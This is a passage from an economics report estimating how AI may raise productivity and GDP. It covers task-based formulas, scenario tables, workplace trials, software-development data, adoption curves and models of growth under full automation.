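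Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with past technologies. If AI matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, labour productivity would grow 1.3 percentage points a year faster, and if it matched the computer boom in the United States after 1995, 0.8 points faster. Their task-based estimate of 0.68 points of TFP growth implies about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth once capital deepening is included, which falls between the two. This agreement only weakly supports the task-based estimate, because the historical method assumes that AI's effect will be comparable to that of electricity or computers. Growth later fell in both cases, to 1.4% a year in Europe after 1932 and 1% in the United States after 2007.

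### The production model behind the three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues extend the same approach so that AI's reach, use and quality change from year to year. They distinguish a task, such as reviewing contracts, from an instance of it, such as one contract review. A scenario sets how many tasks AI affects, in what share of their instances people use it (diffusion), and how much it raises productivity in each. The approximate result is

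*TFP gain ≈ labour share × tasks affected × diffusion × gain per instance*

The gain is measured as a logarithm, so a gain of 0.45 means productivity on the task is 57% higher and the task costs 36% less. For the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2%.

Diffusion and the share of tasks affected each follow an S-curve from the mid-2026 reading to an assumed value for 2030. The ceiling is every instance for diffusion and all cognitive work for affected tasks. The gain per instance follows a straight line.

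The model also specifies how much of this work AI does alone (automation) and how much it does by helping a worker (augmentation). If the cost of a contract review falls from $100 to $64, the $64 goes mainly to the lawyer under augmentation, and to the owners of the computers and software under automation. In the model, automation can also create new tasks for people, which return some income to workers.

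| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain per instance | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Automated share of AI work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, above the path without AI | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Capital stock, above the path without AI | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
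| GDP, above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |

There is less evidence for these inputs in 2030 than today. The three shares of affected tasks span the range that Eloundou and colleagues rated as feasible, and the starting gains of 35–57% come from trials and leading firms. About half of the conversations on Claude's consumer service already look like automation, as do about three-quarters of requests through its developer interface. The diffusion figures for 2030 are assumptions.

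Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. Respondents expected AI to be able to do more than that scenario assumes, but to automate a smaller part of the work. The middle half of the results ran from 3% to 19%. These results reflect public expectations and are weak evidence of what AI will do, but they show how much the model's output varies when people with ordinary differences of opinion choose its five inputs.

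Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that economists who read an early draft disagreed about its scenarios. Some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

### Why GDP rises by more than TFP

In the modest scenario, TFP rises by 0.7% and the capital stock by 2.3%. Capital earns 40% of income, so the additional capital raises GDP by 0.4 × 2.3, or 0.9%. Together, TFP and capital raise GDP by 1.6%. Capital matters even more in the extreme scenario, where GDP rises by 28 log points, or 32.4%. TFP adds nearly 13 points and capital about 21, while higher unemployment subtracts about five.

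Automation accounts for much of the additional capital. In the substantial scenario, if the return on capital stayed the same, higher productivity would raise the capital stock by about 5%, and the computers that replace workers would add about 12%. Two scenarios with the same TFP gain can therefore have quite different GDP gains if one involves more automation.

Korinek and colleagues also assume that investors supply 3% more capital for every 1% rise in its rental price. They concede that saving at historical rates would not provide this much in five years, but argue that AI firms raise money worldwide and can build data centres within a year or two. In the extreme scenario, the GDP gain would be 21.3% if the response were 1%, and 43.3% if capital were unlimited at an unchanged return. In the substantial scenario, the gain ranges from 6.4% to 10.0%.

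GDP in 2030 would be about $33.5 trillion without AI, and the capital stock in the model is 3.5 times GDP, or about $117 trillion. The extreme scenario adds 56.3% to that stock, or $66 trillion. Since the scenarios barely differ before mid-2026, the country would have to add nearly all of it in three and a half years, at about $19 trillion a year. That is around 60% of current US GDP, on top of the roughly 24% that the model's economy invests without AI. Even the substantial scenario needs an extra $4.6 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP. Foreign investors could pay for some of this, but the extreme GDP figure depends at least as much on investment on this scale as on what AI can do.

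### How other forecasters vary the recipe

The Goldman Sachs economists did a similar calculation without a formal economic model. Multiplying their 1.5 points of labour productivity growth by the labour share of 0.6, to remove capital deepening, gives about 0.9 points of TFP growth, a third more than Aghion and Bunel's estimate. The Goldman Sachs ten-year period also starts only once adoption is wide, so it leaves out the slow early years that lower other estimates.

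*Miracle or Myth?*, by OECD economists, multiplies task gains by exposure and likely adoption, as the others do, but it does this for each industry and then feeds the results into a model in which industries buy from one another. When accountants become cheaper, the shops and builders that hire them save money too. A revised version raises the estimate from 0.25–0.6 to 0.3–0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, according to the abstract quoted by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*.

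Arnon's main change at the Penn Wharton Budget Model is to let adoption spread over decades. He projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3% by 2055, according to a table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026). The table deserves some caution because it lists Aghion and Bunel's estimate as 0.2–0.4 points a year, while their own paper gives 0.68.

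Anthropic's projection uses a different saving per task, which its researchers estimated from conversations with Claude instead of trials. The conversations gave a logarithmic gain of 1.6, which means that AI makes people about five times as productive on a task. The result is 0.7–1.8 points of productivity growth a year. *AI Economics* (2026) compares this with Acemoglu's 0.06 and notes that both come from the same accounting framework.

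People tend to bring AI the tasks it does well, and conversation logs don't include the time they later spend checking and correcting the answers. Anthropic's own economists seem to agree that the figure is too high for a forecast. Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from gains of 0.30–0.45, at most about a quarter of that figure, and reach only 0.80 by 2030 in the extreme case.

### Large savings and changing capabilities

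Hulten's theorem gives a first-order approximation, so it is accurate for small changes. Most of these models assume that other tasks cannot easily replace one that gets cheaper. The economy then spends a smaller share of its income on that task as its cost falls, and further savings on it add less to TFP. If the gain from Claude conversations applied to Acemoglu's 4.6% of GDP, the simple formula would give a 3.9% rise in TFP, but the exact version in Korinek and colleagues' model gives only 2.7%. Even if AI did all those tasks for free, the exact gain would be about 5%, while the simple formula would give an infinite one.

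This error is smaller than the uncertainty about the inputs. For the substantial scenario, the simple formula gives 3.2%, while the exact result from production alone is 2.9%. For the extreme scenario, the formula gives 14.4% and the full model gives 13.4%. The other condition, that prices reflect costs, may fail if a few firms control the computing power and data that AI needs. Aghion and Bunel warn that their estimate might be too high if such firms keep competitors out.

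A more serious weakness is that the formula assumes AI stays as good as it was when the tasks were rated and the trials were run, unless forecasters raise the inputs themselves. The mid-2026 readings give an idea of how much this matters. If people use AI for 10% of the instances of 14% of tasks, and productivity on each rises by 35–57%, then AI had already raised TFP by 0.25–0.38%, which is 38–57% of what Acemoglu projected for the whole decade.

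These readings are rough, especially the 10%. Korinek and colleagues chose it because surveys count any firm that uses AI, even though those firms use it for only some of their work. Acemoglu could also reply that the easy tasks come first, so a fast start doesn't reliably predict the rest of the decade. Still, his estimate leaves little room for AI to improve. The Stone Center at MIT, where Acemoglu works, has put the formula online with adjustable inputs and expects the estimates to change as research advances.

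### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only savings on work that people already do. A 1995 forecast of the internet's effects using this formula would have included cheaper mail and faster catalogue orders, but not search engines or video calls, because nobody was yet paying for those tasks. Acemoglu's model allows for new tasks, and he accepts that they can matter more for productivity than savings on old ones. He leaves them out of his estimate because he expects some to be harmful. That is a poor reason to omit them from a GDP forecast, since GDP includes harmful products too.

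New tasks in Korinek and colleagues' model give people work but add no value for being new. They even reduce GDP, because tasks that stay with people need less new capital. By their simplified equations, creating one new task for every four automated lowers GDP in the substantial scenario by nearly two percentage points compared with creating none. We therefore can't use the model to estimate how much new products will add. This omission is partly defensible because GDP also misses much of the benefit of a new service, recording what people pay for it and not what it is worth to them.

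These estimates also leave out improvements to work that machines already do. AI might raise output by improving the software that detects card fraud, for example, without taking over any human task. Acemoglu sets such gains aside because he thinks generative AI affects different tasks from those that earlier software and robots took over. Korinek and colleagues also leave them out, but say the omission may be important.

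Finally, the formula gives the size of a one-off gain, not how quickly it arrives. Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points a year is 6.8% divided by ten years. If adoption took five years, the same gain would add 1.36 points a year, and over twenty years it would add 0.34. Acemoglu's total gain of 0.66% is close to the 0.7% in Korinek's modest scenario, but the MIT Stone Center lists them as 0.07 and 0.12 points a year because the first is spread over ten years and the second over six. The Center warns that its annual rates do not apply beyond the chosen period. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the additional growth to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, unless AI also speeds up research.

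Jones and Tonetti give a reason some of it might continue. In their model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people. They estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people across the sectors they studied.

If AI improved at that pace on the 4.6% of GDP in Acemoglu's estimate, it would add 0.07 points to growth every year after adoption had ended, as much as his annual figure during adoption. On Aghion and Bunel's inputs, it would add about 0.5 points. Korinek and colleagues include some of this effect. Their gain per instance stays constant in the modest scenario, but rises by about three points a year in the substantial scenario and ten in the extreme one. The contribution would shrink over time if the automated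 tasks made up a shrinking share of spending, which depends on how easily cheap machine work can substitute for the work that people still do.

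## From time saved on a task to widespread use in firms

The task formula multiplies how much AI saves on a piece of work by how much of that work people give to it. Researchers can observe both in firms, but for each, the figure that is easiest to collect tends to be too high. Trials usually time a single step rather than all the work that goes into the finished product customers pay for. Surveys count every firm that uses AI, even if AI does 1% of its work.

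### What trials at work have measured

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour, so each issue took about 13% less of their time.

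Beginners gained most. Less skilled agents resolved about 30% more issues, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it. They also kept some of the gain when outages stopped the suggestions, so they had learned from them. A profession with fewer beginners would presumably gain less than 15%. Experienced workers also use such tools less. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which the weakest fifth of customer service workers followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the strongest fifth 18%.

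Companies have since moved from assistants that suggest replies to agents that do the task themselves. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one such agent on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the agent on routine chats and take over when necessary, and 345 to answer every chat themselves.

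The AI finished 35% of the chats it started alone, and these took 65% less time than comparable chats with a human. In another 44%, it couldn't handle the customer's request and a worker had to step in, and these chats took 19% longer than if a human had handled them throughout. Across all routine chats, the time fell by 17%, and customers rated the service 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. Routine chats were only 5.8% of the total, so the average chat became 3.2% shorter. Even if the AI had saved 65% on every routine chat, the direct gain would have been under 4%.

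More than half of the small overall gain seems to have come from chats that the AI did not handle. Workers with fewer routine chats to answer gave more attention to the others, which became 1.8% shorter and received slightly better ratings. These were 94% of all chats, so they contributed about 1.7 points, compared with one point from the routine chats. (The estimates come from separate calculations and do not add up exactly to 3.2.) The task formula leaves out this kind of benefit because it counts only savings on the tasks that AI does. Chat length is also an imperfect measure of labour, since these workers handled about three chats at once.

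Newer models could probably finish more chats alone and take on a larger share of them, so the 3.2% is a poor estimate of what an AI agent would save today. The calculation still applies, because even a large saving on a small part of a job reduces the total only slightly.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial in which 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced work as good as that of pairs without it, so AI could halve the labour required for this step. But the company earns nothing from a product idea until it has developed, made and sold the product, and those steps involve many more people.

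A well-known trial with programmers found that AI slowed them down. From February to June 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers choose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

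METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI had cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable. Many developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden it. The missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the true gain is larger.

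The 19% slowdown was measured among people who knew their code extremely well and used the tools of early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. The second trial also shows that such experiments become harder to run as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's judgement of their own productivity. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April. The median reported gain was three times in speed and 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. METR expects the gain in speed to overstate the gain in value because AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in two hours that would have taken her twenty. She is ten times as fast on that task, but if the dashboard was worth only three hours of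 her time, she would not have built it without AI, and the real gain is one hour.

The same people estimated their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial, which was under way that month with different people, found a slowdown. METR's staff, who knew that result, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and judged both claims too high.

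### From faster code to finished software

Software is a good place to follow time saved on a task through to the finished product because programmers' tools record each step. A developer saves a set of changes as a commit, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to check a group of commits and add them to the product. The team later publishes a new version, called a release.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools, and compared each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work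 alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

| Measure of output | With AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain is 180% in commits but 30% in releases. With each generation of tools, releases rose much less than lines of code. Autocomplete more than tripled lines of code and raised releases by 10%, while agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%.

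Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work between the steps. Someone has to review the code, make it work with the rest of the product and decide when to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next, which means that additional code is a poor replacement for people's time. As an illustration, suppose that code and human effort count equally:

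*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent of 3 comes from the elasticity (1 ÷ 0.25 − 1), and both inputs start at one. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code, or even an unlimited amount, raises it by 26%. AI can raise output by more than that only if it also speeds up the human steps.

Counting releases could understate the gain, since a release with twenty new features counts the same as one with two. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found little sign of a large gain that the release counts had missed. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in most of the marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps do not attract even a modest number of users. The additional apps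 may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data do not show which. Flat usage does not prove that consumers gained nothing, because people have limited time for apps and an app can become more valuable without taking up more of it. The marketplaces also leave out the software that companies write for their own use.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had access to one such company's internal records. In June 2025, the technology chief of this mid-sized software business told its engineers to double their number of pull requests within a year. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. (This average covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months.)

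Only part of that increase is clearly due to AI. He et al.'s main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, though the 18% gain was not statistically significant. He et al. think both figures understate a gain that grows with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about twice its earlier level after nine months. If that pattern is typical, trials lasting a few weeks miss most of the benefit.

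Developers' output also rose more in newer code, by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This may help explain METR's 2025 result, which also came from large, mature projects.

The company then ran short of people to check the code. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company relied more on AI for reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Developers have not had to reverse a larger share of changes since then, but that measure would miss problems that build up slowly, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to change.

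He and colleagues consider their result an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on spending and had a lot of new code. Its spending on one tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The April rate is about $10,000 a year, which is small compared with a software engineer's pay.

A forecast depends heavily on which of these measures goes into the formula. A developer who makes 2.8 times as many commits needs 64% less time for each one, while a developer who produces 30% more releases needs only 23% less time for each. Acemoglu assumed a labour saving of 27%, which he took from trials of much weaker tools. The 23% and 27% are only roughly comparable, because the 23% is an average over everything AI users do, including work without AI. Still, the comparison suggests that much better tools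 have so far raised the saving on finished software by far less than the coding figures imply.

Few researchers have measured whether these gains raise a company's sales. Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard did so in an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. All the firms received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms, completed 12% more tasks, was 18% more likely to win paying customers and earned about 1.9 times as much revenue. Startup revenue varies so much that a few successes can move the average, and some of the extra sales may have been taken from competitors, which would add little to GDP. Still, the result suggests that many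 firms have the tools but do not know where to use them.

### Firms that use AI and work that AI does

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share that said yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to an August 2026 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

This figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Weighting firms by employment can give a very different answer. If 99 firms have ten employees each, one firm has 990, and only the large firm uses AI, adoption is 1% by number of firms and 50% by employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research showing that larger firms have been more likely to adopt AI, so the share of Americans who work at a firm that uses it is probably above 22%. The employment-weighted figure is a better guide to AI's effect on GDP, but it also counts workers whose employer uses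 AI only in another department.

Neither figure measures how much of the work AI does. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with the company's "created by AI" label rose from near zero to about 90%. In Alibaba's trial, only 5.8% of chats were suitable for AI. Both companies would count equally as AI users. US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

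Another problem with surveys of managers is that companies are assessing themselves. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, and "any effect" includes very small ones. The unchanged share could mean that the agents are not yet raising profits, or that competition forces firms to pass their savings on to customers, in which case GDP would rise but profits would not.

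### The logistic adoption curve

Adoption usually follows an S-curve too, because non-users eventually run out. The logistic formula for the share of firms or tasks using a technology at time *t* is

*share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − midpoint)))*

The ceiling is the share that will eventually adopt. The midpoint is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets the speed of adoption. On this curve, the ratio of current users to those who have yet to adopt grows by the same factor every year, so anyone who assumes a ceiling can calculate *r* from the adoption share at two dates.

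With a ceiling of 100%, the Census figures give a ratio of users to non-users of 0.22 (18 to 82) at the start and 0.28 (22 to 78) eight months later. The ratio therefore grows by about 46% a year, and *r* is 0.38. At that pace, half of US firms would use AI 3.4 years after the second reading, and 90% would after 9.2 years. With a ceiling of 50%, *r* is 0.50, and adoption reaches 45% after 4.9 years and then nearly stops. Both curves fit the two readings exactly. The projections are also sensitive to small errors in the readings. If the second reading had been 21% instead of 22%, the first curve would take 4.6 years to reach half of firms instead of 3.4.

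The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues imply quite different speeds for diffusion, the share of affected work that people do with AI.

| Scenario | Share in mid-2026 | Share at the start of 2030 | *r* | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 10% | 20% | 0.23 | 2036 | 2045 |
| Substantial | 10% | 40% | 0.51 | late 2030 | 2035 |
| Extreme | 10% | 60% | 0.74 | mid-2029 | 2032 |

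The Census pace of 0.38 lies between the modest and substantial scenarios. It only weakly supports either, because the share of work done with AI within a firm can grow much faster or slower than the number of firms using AI.

Adoption adds most to growth at the midpoint, when the share rises by *r* ÷ 4 a year. In the substantial scenario, that is about 13 percentage points a year in late 2030. With the scenario's 2030 values for the other inputs, this would add 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.13 × 0.45, or roughly one percentage point, to annual TFP growth. After that, the contribution would shrink even as AI kept spreading, unless AI also became more capable.

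### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics may also misstate the gains while firms are adapting. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. In their account, a major new technology requires firms to spend heavily on redesigning processes, retraining staff and organising data. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below its true level at first and later rises above it.

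Suppose a company with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It moves ten workers to reorganising the business around AI, and sales fall to $9 million. Measured labour productivity drops by 10%, although the company has produced roughly $1 million worth of improvements to itself. After three years, the ten workers return to their old jobs and sales rise to $11 million, so measured productivity is 10% higher than at the start. But the company has invested roughly $3 million in the reorganisation. At a return of 15% a year, that investment accounts for $450,000 of the additional $1 million. Statisticians who missed the investment would attribute the whole $1 million to TFP.

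For a whole economy, the error in measured TFP growth is approximately

*(unmeasured capital's share of income × its growth) − (unmeasured investment's share of output × its growth)*

Early on, investment in unmeasured capital grows quickly while the stock is still small, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock earns a large return, and measured growth becomes too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, after adjusting for unmeasured capital related to computer hardware and software, US TFP was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

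The theory is hard to test with national statistics, because weak productivity growth fits both a J-curve and a technology that has little effect. Data on individual firms would be more informative. It would count against the theory if the firms that spent most on reorganising were no more productive several years later than similar firms that spent little. It would also count against the theory if researchers could not find the missing investment. Unmeasured investment by US firms would have to rise by about $310 billion in a single year to hide one percentage point of that year's growth, and an increase that large should be visible in what companies pay consultants, trainers and their own project teams.

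The existing evidence is mixed. Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 show that US firms adopting AI in industrial production lost productivity at first. Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster on average. Part of the early loss came from real disruption, such as a buildup of half-finished goods, rather than a gap in the statistics. At the software company, by contrast, pull requests per developer rose as soon as people started using AI, so the tools evidently saved more time than people spent learning them. Programmers may be an exception, since they could start without changing much else about their work.

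### What sets the pace

AI adoption could be unusually fast because firms can use AI on computers they already own, while a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to rebuild the factory. Employees can also try AI without waiting for a company project. The technology improves as it spreads, and coding tools have gone through three generations in about four years. Software development shows how quickly a willing firm can change. If the share of pull requests with the AI label went from 5% to 90% in the ten months after the announcement, *r* would be about 6, eight times the value in the extreme scenario.

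The case for a slower pace is that a firm's willingness to use AI is not enough. The software company could choose to let AI check its code because most of the harm from a mistake would fall on the company. A hospital or an engineering firm often cannot make that choice alone. The law may require a licensed professional to approve the work, and after an accident a court or an insurer will ask who checked it. If a professional has to read everything AI drafts, reading speed limits output, however fast the drafting becomes. Even with better models, this limit remains until someone changes the rules or accepts the liability.

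Reorganisation takes time even where no regulator is involved. The software company had a public target and no limit on AI spending, and it still took ten months to double its output of pull requests. The gain was small in its older code, which people had built up over a decade. Most established companies, with their old systems and procedures, are probably more like that older code than the new projects. Competition could shorten the delay, because new firms can organise around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals, but they need years to grow large enough to affect GDP.

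On balance, the evidence supports the view that first use of AI spreads quickly and deep use more slowly. This makes the substantial scenario's speed plausible for office work, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. The extreme scenario requires that by the start of 2030 AI does 60% of the work it is capable of, and that work includes much of what is done in hospitals, schools, banks and government offices. But the best evidence of rapid gains comes from programming, where a faulty change is usually easy to reverse.

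## How far AI can replace labour, and what the remaining human tasks hold back

Task-based forecasts assume that people will keep doing most of the work and estimate how much AI saves on the rest. Projections of explosive growth assume that machines will eventually do all the work. The difference matters for growth because a country can invest part of its output in more machines but cannot produce more workers that way. Today, a company that doubles its computers and buildings without hiring anyone produces far less than twice as much. If the computers could also do the employees' jobs, output would double, and the additional output would pay for more computers.

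### Growth when machines can do all the work

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the models that economists have built on this idea. In the simplest one, output is proportional to the capital stock, so both grow at the same rate:

*growth rate = saving rate × yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation rate*

Suppose a country saves 25% of its output, its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Each dollar of capital then produces 29 cents of output a year. Of the 7 cents saved, 5 replace worn-out capital, so the economy grows by about 2% a year, which rich countries already achieve with human workers. If each dollar of capital instead produced a dollar of output a year, growth would be 25% − 5%, or 20%. Growth of 30% would require $1.40 of output per dollar of capital. Growth also depends on how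 long the machines last. At a dollar of output per dollar of capital, it would be only 5% if they lost 20% of their value each year.

Explosive growth therefore requires machines that can do everything and are cheap for what they produce. Another model in the same review can be used to estimate roughly how cheap they must be. In this model, machines that do a worker's job are interchangeable with workers, and both need ordinary equipment and buildings. Suppose a worker produces $150,000 a year with $525,000 of equipment and earns $90,000. Investors divide their money between equipment and worker-replacing machines to produce the most. The table shows growth once machines do nearly all the work, with saving still at 25% and depreciation at 5%.

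| Cost of a machine that does one worker's job | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth from investment alone | Worker's yearly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $0.20 | 0.1% | $61,000 |
| $100,000 | $0.39 | 4.9% | $39,000 |
| $50,000 | $0.60 | 9.9% | $30,000 |
| $20,000 | $1.04 | 20.9% | $21,000 |
| $12,000 | $1.41 | 30.2% | $17,000 |

Firms would start buying these machines at about $790,000 each, the price at which saving a $90,000 wage matches the return on other capital. At prices between that and about $12,000, machines would replace workers without causing explosive growth at this saving rate. The $12,000 price is easier to reach than it looks, because a $50,000 machine that works all 168 hours of the week does the work of four people. If the country saved half its output, machines could cost $38,000 each and still produce 30% growth.

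If machines keep getting cheaper, the growth rate rises every year. Trammell and Korinek describe robots whose numbers double in the first year and triple in the second. They also point out that full automation does not require a sudden fall in costs. If a machine can be built for every job at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. The argument does not establish when this would happen, and at 2% wage growth it could take a very long time.

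Replacing labour also requires enough savings to finance the machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) examines the risk that automation cuts wages, and with them workers' savings, before the owners of machines earn enough to pay for the next round of investment. Automation becomes self-financing only once savings from capital and machine income cover its whole cost. The risk may be small, because people who live mainly from capital tend to save more of their income than people who live from wages, so a shift of income towards owners would raise the saving rate.

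### When people still do some of the work

The results change if people keep even a small part of the work. To analyse this, economists use the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. For two kinds of work, one done by AI and one by people, it is

*output = [s × AI work^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) × human work^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

Here both quantities are multiples of their present level, *s* is the share of spending that now goes to the work AI takes over, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to

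*output = 1 ÷ (s ÷ AI work + (1 − s) ÷ human work)*

If AI does its part for free and without limit, the first term in the brackets falls to zero. If the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). But the people and equipment that used to do the AI's part can move to the other work. If they are as productive there, that work also grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*), and output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)² in total.

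| Share of spending that AI makes free | Output gain if other inputs stay put | Output gain if freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% | 56% |
| 50% | 100% | 300% |

Even if half the economy became free to produce, output would only quadruple, which is a very large level effect. If that happened over twenty years, output would grow about 7% a year, and growth would then return to whatever pace people can improve at.

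The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The next table shows output as a multiple of its present level, with AI's initial share of spending kept at 20% and the other work unchanged.

| Elasticity of substitution | AI work × 10 | AI work × 1,000 | AI work without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | no limit |
| 2 | 2.1 | 51 | no limit |

If the elasticity is one, AI's share of spending stays at 20%, and each doubling of its work adds 15% to output. If it is above one, customers shift their spending towards whatever AI makes cheap, and output eventually grows almost as fast as AI's work.

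When the elasticity of substitution is below one, AI's share of spending shrinks as AI does more work. In the first row, the share drops from 20% to 2.4% when AI's work grows tenfold. Economists call this process Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. Musicians take as long to play a string quartet as they did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay in other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending, and total growth falls towards their pace.

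Computers seem to fit this pattern. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that a pocket device now has over 100 million times as many transistors as a computer chip of the early 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers has fallen. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s, when firms found new uses for computers quickly enough to outweigh falling prices, and has since dropped to about 3%. AI could bring another such rise, even though the share has fallen over the past 25 years.

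Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. He calculates that unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, software's present share of the economy. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, reports a calculation in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The CES formula gives this figure with an elasticity of 0.2 if the people replaced produce nothing afterwards. If they move to the remaining work and are as productive there, output rises by 138%. The true figure would lie between the two, since many displaced people would find new jobs but be less productive in them. The 19% is therefore a better estimate of the immediate effect than of the effect ten years later.

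### Estimates of the elasticity

Most estimates measure how easily firms substitute capital for labour, and they vary widely. Jones and Christopher Tonetti cite three. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined many earlier studies and favour an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5–0.7, and Young (2025) finds 0.4–0.5.

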